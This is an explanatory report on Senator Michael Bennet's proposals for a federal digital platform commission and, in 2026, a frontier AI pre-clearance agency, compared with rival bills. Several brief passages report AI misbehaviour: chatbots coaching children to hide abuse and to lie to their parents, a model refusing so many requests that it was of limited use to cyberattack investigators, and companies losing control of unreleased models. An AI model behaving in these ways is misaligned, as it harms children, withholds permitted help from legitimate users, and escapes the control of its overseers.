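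The free-speech objection is more serious. Techdirt argued that recommendations are opinions, so regulating them means regulating speech. It added that the First Amendment protects much of the disinformation and hate speech Bennet complained about, and warned that a future Trump administration could abuse a power to police "deceptive bias". The conservative outlet Blaze Media's *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency* likened the plan to a disinformation board the Biden administration had abandoned.

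Feld replied that the rulemaking process would restrain the commission and that companies could challenge it in court. Many of the proposed rules would also require disclosure rather than dictate what a platform must carry or remove. The disclosure argument is weaker for the rule on biased algorithms, because the commission would have to decide which rankings are unfair. Later events also support Techdirt's warning. If the bill had passed in 2022, Trump would now be choosing the commission's chair and filling its vacancies. The bill does not specify when a president could dismiss a commissioner.

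Others doubted the need for another agency alongside the FTC, the FCC and the Justice Department. Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a former FCC employee, told The Spectator that he preferred bills giving existing agencies better tools. Bennet's bill would require the agencies to consult one another and sign agreements on shared work, but it does not settle who prevails when they disagree. In a later letter, Bennet and three other senators argued that dividing oversight among agencies leaves gaps for companies to exploit. That is a fair point about the present system, but adding a regulator without removing powers from the others would not end the division.

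Thomas Lenard, an economist at the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, thought the commission would slow innovation. Bennet had appealed to history to support his proposal. In RealClearPolicy's *The Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be a Big Mistake* (2022), Lenard countered that federal regulators had kept trucking rates and air fares above competitive levels, and that the FCC had delayed mobile phones for years. He also objected that neither the commission nor the Code Council would have to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits.

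Supporters answered that the right rules could encourage competition. Fiona Scott Morton, an economist at Yale, said making dominant platforms work with other services would help smaller rivals, while clear rules would still let the platforms innovate. The commission would have to tailor its rules to a company's size and could exempt companies from them. Lenard's transport examples involved controls on prices and services, which are not among the rules Bennet's bill asks the commission to consider. But his complaint about costs is still valid, and a simple amendment could have addressed it.

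### A rival bill, and the fate of both

On July 27, 2023, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced their own bill, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. It would also create a commission, but the largest platforms would need a license to operate, which the agency could revoke for repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct. Top executives would have to certify each year that their company was following the rules. Bennet left most of the rules to his commission, while Warren and Graham wrote many into their bill. According to Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, those rules would ban dominant platforms from favoring their own products and might force companies such as Google and Amazon to spin off their cloud businesses. Lenhart also noted that the bill lacks a requirement for platforms to give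 outside researchers access to data. Bennet's bill includes a pilot program for such access.

In January 2024 the two pairs of senators wrote jointly to Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, who had been holding forums on AI, and urged Congress to create a new agency. They argued in *Bennet, Graham, Warren, Welch Urge Leader Schumer to Establish New Agency* (2024) that it would be a mistake to "fixate on AI" and ignore the wider dangers of the same industry. Graham's signature gave the idea some Republican support, although he did not cosponsor Bennet's bill.

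None of the bills got a committee vote. Bennet's 2022 bill had no cosponsors and died in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB4201* (2022), and Welch's nearly identical House version died in committee too. The 2023 bill was referred to Commerce the day it was introduced, with no further action recorded. The Warren-Graham bill went to the Judiciary Committee and advanced no further.

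Republican reluctance to create agencies partly explains this, since most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. But Democrats chaired the Senate's committees in both Congresses and still did not advance Bennet's bill. Senator Peter Welch argued for it at a Commerce subcommittee hearing in May 2024 (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch Highlights Need for Independent Tech Agency to Protect Small Business*, 2024). The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

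## How did artificial intelligence change what Bennet proposes?

In 2023 Bennet mostly treated AI as one more reason to create his platform commission. He then worked on narrower questions, such as how the government uses AI and whether Washington should stop states from regulating it. By September 2026 he wanted a federal agency to examine frontier models before companies could release them.

### Letters and bills in 2023

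In March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bennet wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot makers about risks to children. He cited a chatbot that had told a child how to cover bruises before a visit with child protective services, according to Gizmodo. Another had reportedly advised a 13-year-old girl on lying to her parents so that she could see a 31-year-old man. In June he asked large technology companies to label content made by AI, but, as with his letters to Facebook, they did not have to comply.

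His first AI bill that year, the ASSESS AI Act, dealt only with the government. It would have had a task force spend 18 months reviewing how federal agencies use AI and recommending ways to protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The bill died without a vote. In October 2023, President Biden ordered agencies to do some of the same work, but President Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025.

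In June 2023, Bennet introduced the Global Technology Leadership Act with the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Todd Young. It would have created an office to compare the United States with rivals such as China in AI and other important technologies. The bill did not become law.

Bennet also tried to influence the broader AI legislation that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was planning. In August 2023 he urged Schumer to start from general principles and suggested requirements for AI developers, including risk assessments, outside audits and standards for disclosing AI, according to Sen. Bennet's office (2023). None of these would by itself have required a company to get permission before releasing a model.

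Schumer held the first of his AI forums on September 13. He did not endorse a new agency, but told Axios (2023) that the idea had support in the room. Bennet told the same outlet that Congress should "learn from our failure to regulate social media" and that the matter was "life and death, man." Six days after the forum, Bennet wrote to Schumer, again asking for a new agency and offering his platform bill as the way to create one.

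In interviews that week, Bennet said he wanted an agency "like the FCC or like the FDA", according to his office's *As Tech CEOs Come to Washington, Bennet Pushes For New Federal Body* (2023). The FCC mostly writes rules and issues licenses to broadcasters and other users of the airwaves, while the FDA must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. The commission in Bennet's bill was much closer to the FCC. It could have audited the largest platforms' algorithms, but companies would not have needed its approval to release an AI model.

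Schumer's working group published its plan for AI legislation in May 2024. It left the details to the existing committees and did not recommend a new agency.

### State laws and preemption

In October 2025, Bennet's campaign for governor released a plan on phones, social media and companion chatbots, which are programs designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. The plan returned to the subject of his March 2023 letter, but as governor he could have signed laws that bind companies. It depended on states keeping the power to regulate AI, which Trump challenged two months later. Bennet lost the primary and with it the chance to carry out the plan.

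Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can decide how much state law a federal law preempts. For example, a federal law might require AI companies to test their models once a year. Colorado could still require a test every six months if Congress made the annual test a minimum, but not if Congress made it the only permitted standard.

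A president cannot override a state law by order alone. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump therefore told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. He also asked for a draft federal law that would preempt the state laws.

In *Bennet Statement on President Trump’s Executive Order Blocking State-Level AI Laws* (Sen. Bennet's office, 2025), Bennet called the order "a dangerous overreach of power" and said it weakened Colorado's ability to protect children and consumers. He said states must be free to act until Congress passes a bipartisan law, but did not say whether they should keep their own rules afterward. Welch went further in January 2026 and joined a bill to stop the administration from carrying out the order, according to *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump’s Illegal Executive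 Order* (Sen. Welch's office, 2026).

Trump's order had singled out Colorado's 2024 AI law. The law covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, loans and health care. It required the developers of these systems and the organizations using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A large employer that screened job applicants with AI, for example, would have had to run a risk management program, assess the system's effects every year and tell applicants about it. A rejected applicant could have corrected wrong data and appealed.

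Businesses objected to the cost, and the legislature delayed the law and then rewrote it in 2026, before it took effect. The new version, due to start in January 2027, drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments. Employers must still tell applicants that they use the system, explain rejections, and let applicants correct errors and ask for human review. Colorado's own legislature had thus given up much of the law that Bennet wanted to protect from Washington.

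### The Federal Digital Commission

Bennet returned to federal regulation in 2026. In May he used his seat on the Intelligence Committee to add to the annual intelligence bill measures on the security risks of spreading AI technology, according to his office's *Bennet Secures Key Provisions in Senate Fiscal Year 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026). Over the summer, whistleblower accounts and a series of incidents involving AI agents increased the pressure on Congress to act.

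On September 23, Bennet and Welch proposed the Federal Digital Commission, an agency that would both regulate large technology companies and try to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. The announcement, as listed by Targeted News Service, gives it three main powers:

- It would conduct a pre-clearance review of frontier models, meaning an examination that a model must go through before release.
- It could pause the release of a model that lacks the necessary safeguards.
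- It could impose civil penalties of up to 15 percent of a company's global revenue in the previous year.

The penalty cap is the same percentage of revenue as in Bennet's earlier bills, so a company with $100 billion in revenue would again face at most $15 billion. A young developer with $1 billion in revenue would risk at most $150 million, even if its model were just as dangerous, so the power to pause a release would matter more for that developer.

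The main change from the 2023 bill is pre-clearance, which would require a company to get the commission's approval before releasing a model. Pre-clearance suits harms that can't be undone. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), anyone can copy them, so a later order to withdraw the model would achieve little.

It is unclear whether the senators have introduced the plan as a bill. Keith (2026), in *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create ‘Digital FCC’*, reported that they had reintroduced the Digital Platform Commission Act, which would create a Federal Digital Platform Commission. In his announcement, Bennet uses the newer name and describes releasing a "proposal". His description of its status is probably more accurate.

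Much of the procedure is also unknown, including which models the commission would review. A rule could cover every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which is easy to check but would miss capable models trained with less. It could instead cover models with dangerous abilities, but then someone would have to test each model to know whether the rule applied.

It is also not known who would do the testing, what a model would have to pass, or how long the commission would have. The deadline could decide how strict the system is. An understaffed commission could block a model just by falling behind if explicit approval were required, but it could let a dangerous model through if approval came automatically after, say, 60 days.

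Two further unknowns are whether a company could appeal and whether states could keep stricter laws. The 2023 bill let companies appeal penalties to a federal court, and the new plan may let them appeal a paused release there too. An appeal that took a year would be of little use if the company's model were outdated by then.

### The rival plans

Bennet and Welch's proposal competed with several others. On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department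 of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, though it had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

The plan with the best prospects that month was probably a draft by Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed over how much power the government should have.

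Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, followed on October 7 with six principles for new laws and executive action, set out in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). She wanted a federal role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

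| Proposal | Government's role before release | Other main features | Form in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennet-Welch | Reviews frontier models and can pause a release | One agency for AI and large technology companies; penalties up to 15% of global revenue | Proposal |
| Sanders-Casar | Must approve advanced systems | Superintelligence ban; pause on development; up to 20 years in prison for some violations | Bill |
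| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar | Can block certain unsafe models | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks; overrides state AI laws | Unpublished draft |
| Cantwell | Has a role in testing models | Covers catastrophic risks and other harms | Six principles |

Bennet's plan falls between the Sanders bill and the negotiators' draft. It would let companies keep developing more capable models, but a new agency responsible for much more than AI safety would check them.

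The House had a milder bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. Under the bill, developers would publish their safety plans, report on models before deploying them and notify the government of serious incidents, according to a supporter's statement collected by Capitol Releases. The bill would also give the government emergency powers. Representative Ro Khanna wanted new models certified and, like Bennet, called for a new agency, according to Semafor.

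Others thought Congress was not ready to choose among such plans. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposed a bipartisan commission, like the one formed after the September 11 attacks, to work out what role the government should have. According to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), Democrats debated how to pass AI safeguards quickly after they won the Senate in November, and one senator suggested a select committee for the purpose. A new committee might help Bennet, who has no seat on the Commerce Committee, but only if his party's leaders put him on it.

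### Arguments over approval before release

A common objection is that government review will slow American companies and help their Chinese competitors. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Sen. Schiff's office, makes a version of this argument. It warns that customers may switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process can suddenly cut off access to American ones. Companies may also make their models too cautious to satisfy the government. One frontier model had refused so many requests that it was of limited use to people investigating cyberattacks.

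These complaints are mainly about the secrecy and unpredictability of a system that already exists. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to remove public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and pointed out that the administration had not published its framework or made clear which models it covers.

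Bennet's commission should therefore be compared with this informal system as well as with having no review. A law with public criteria, deadlines and appeals would give companies more certainty than they have now. Whether his proposal would do so depends on the missing details. As with the platform bill, a later administration could abuse the commission's power.

Companies also worry that the government could block a model on vague grounds. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic privately offered lawmakers. Under the bill, the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

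That threshold would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it could be very hard to meet before a model is in use. Bennet's test appears to be whether a company has taken the necessary precautions, so the commission could act without first predicting a disaster. But unless the law defines "necessary", the commission could keep asking for more safeguards, and a company could not know when it had done enough.

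Proposals also differ on who should test the models. In Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator would still have reason to please a company that might hire it again. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked for mandatory independent audits under government standards. Government testers would have fewer conflicts of interest, but they would need skills that AI companies pay a great deal for and would probably still depend on the companies for access and information.

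A more basic problem is that a review at release may come too late. ARI's coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and it wanted examinations before internal use as well. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. If Bennet's review applies only to public release, it would miss any accident in that period. Extending the review to internal use would cover that period but involve the government much more deeply in research.

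*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary on Cantwell's framework from the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal law would help only if it replaced the states' rules, because companies would otherwise face a costly and confusing patchwork. ARI's coalition instead wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, so that Congress would not trade strong state laws for a weaker national one. Londono's argument is stronger for testing the models themselves than for laws like Colorado's, because a developer usually releases the same model in every state, while Colorado's law mostly governs how a local employer or landlord uses AI.

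Bennet's decision to put AI and large technology companies under one agency also makes his plan harder to pass. In 2024 he and three other senators argued that "piecemeal efforts to regulate technology have failed", according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet, and several large technology companies run both platforms and AI models. But by September 2026 leading senators from both parties were negotiating over catastrophic AI risks, while no committee had voted on Bennet's platform bill. Combining platform regulation with the AI review would give opponents of the first a reason to reject both.
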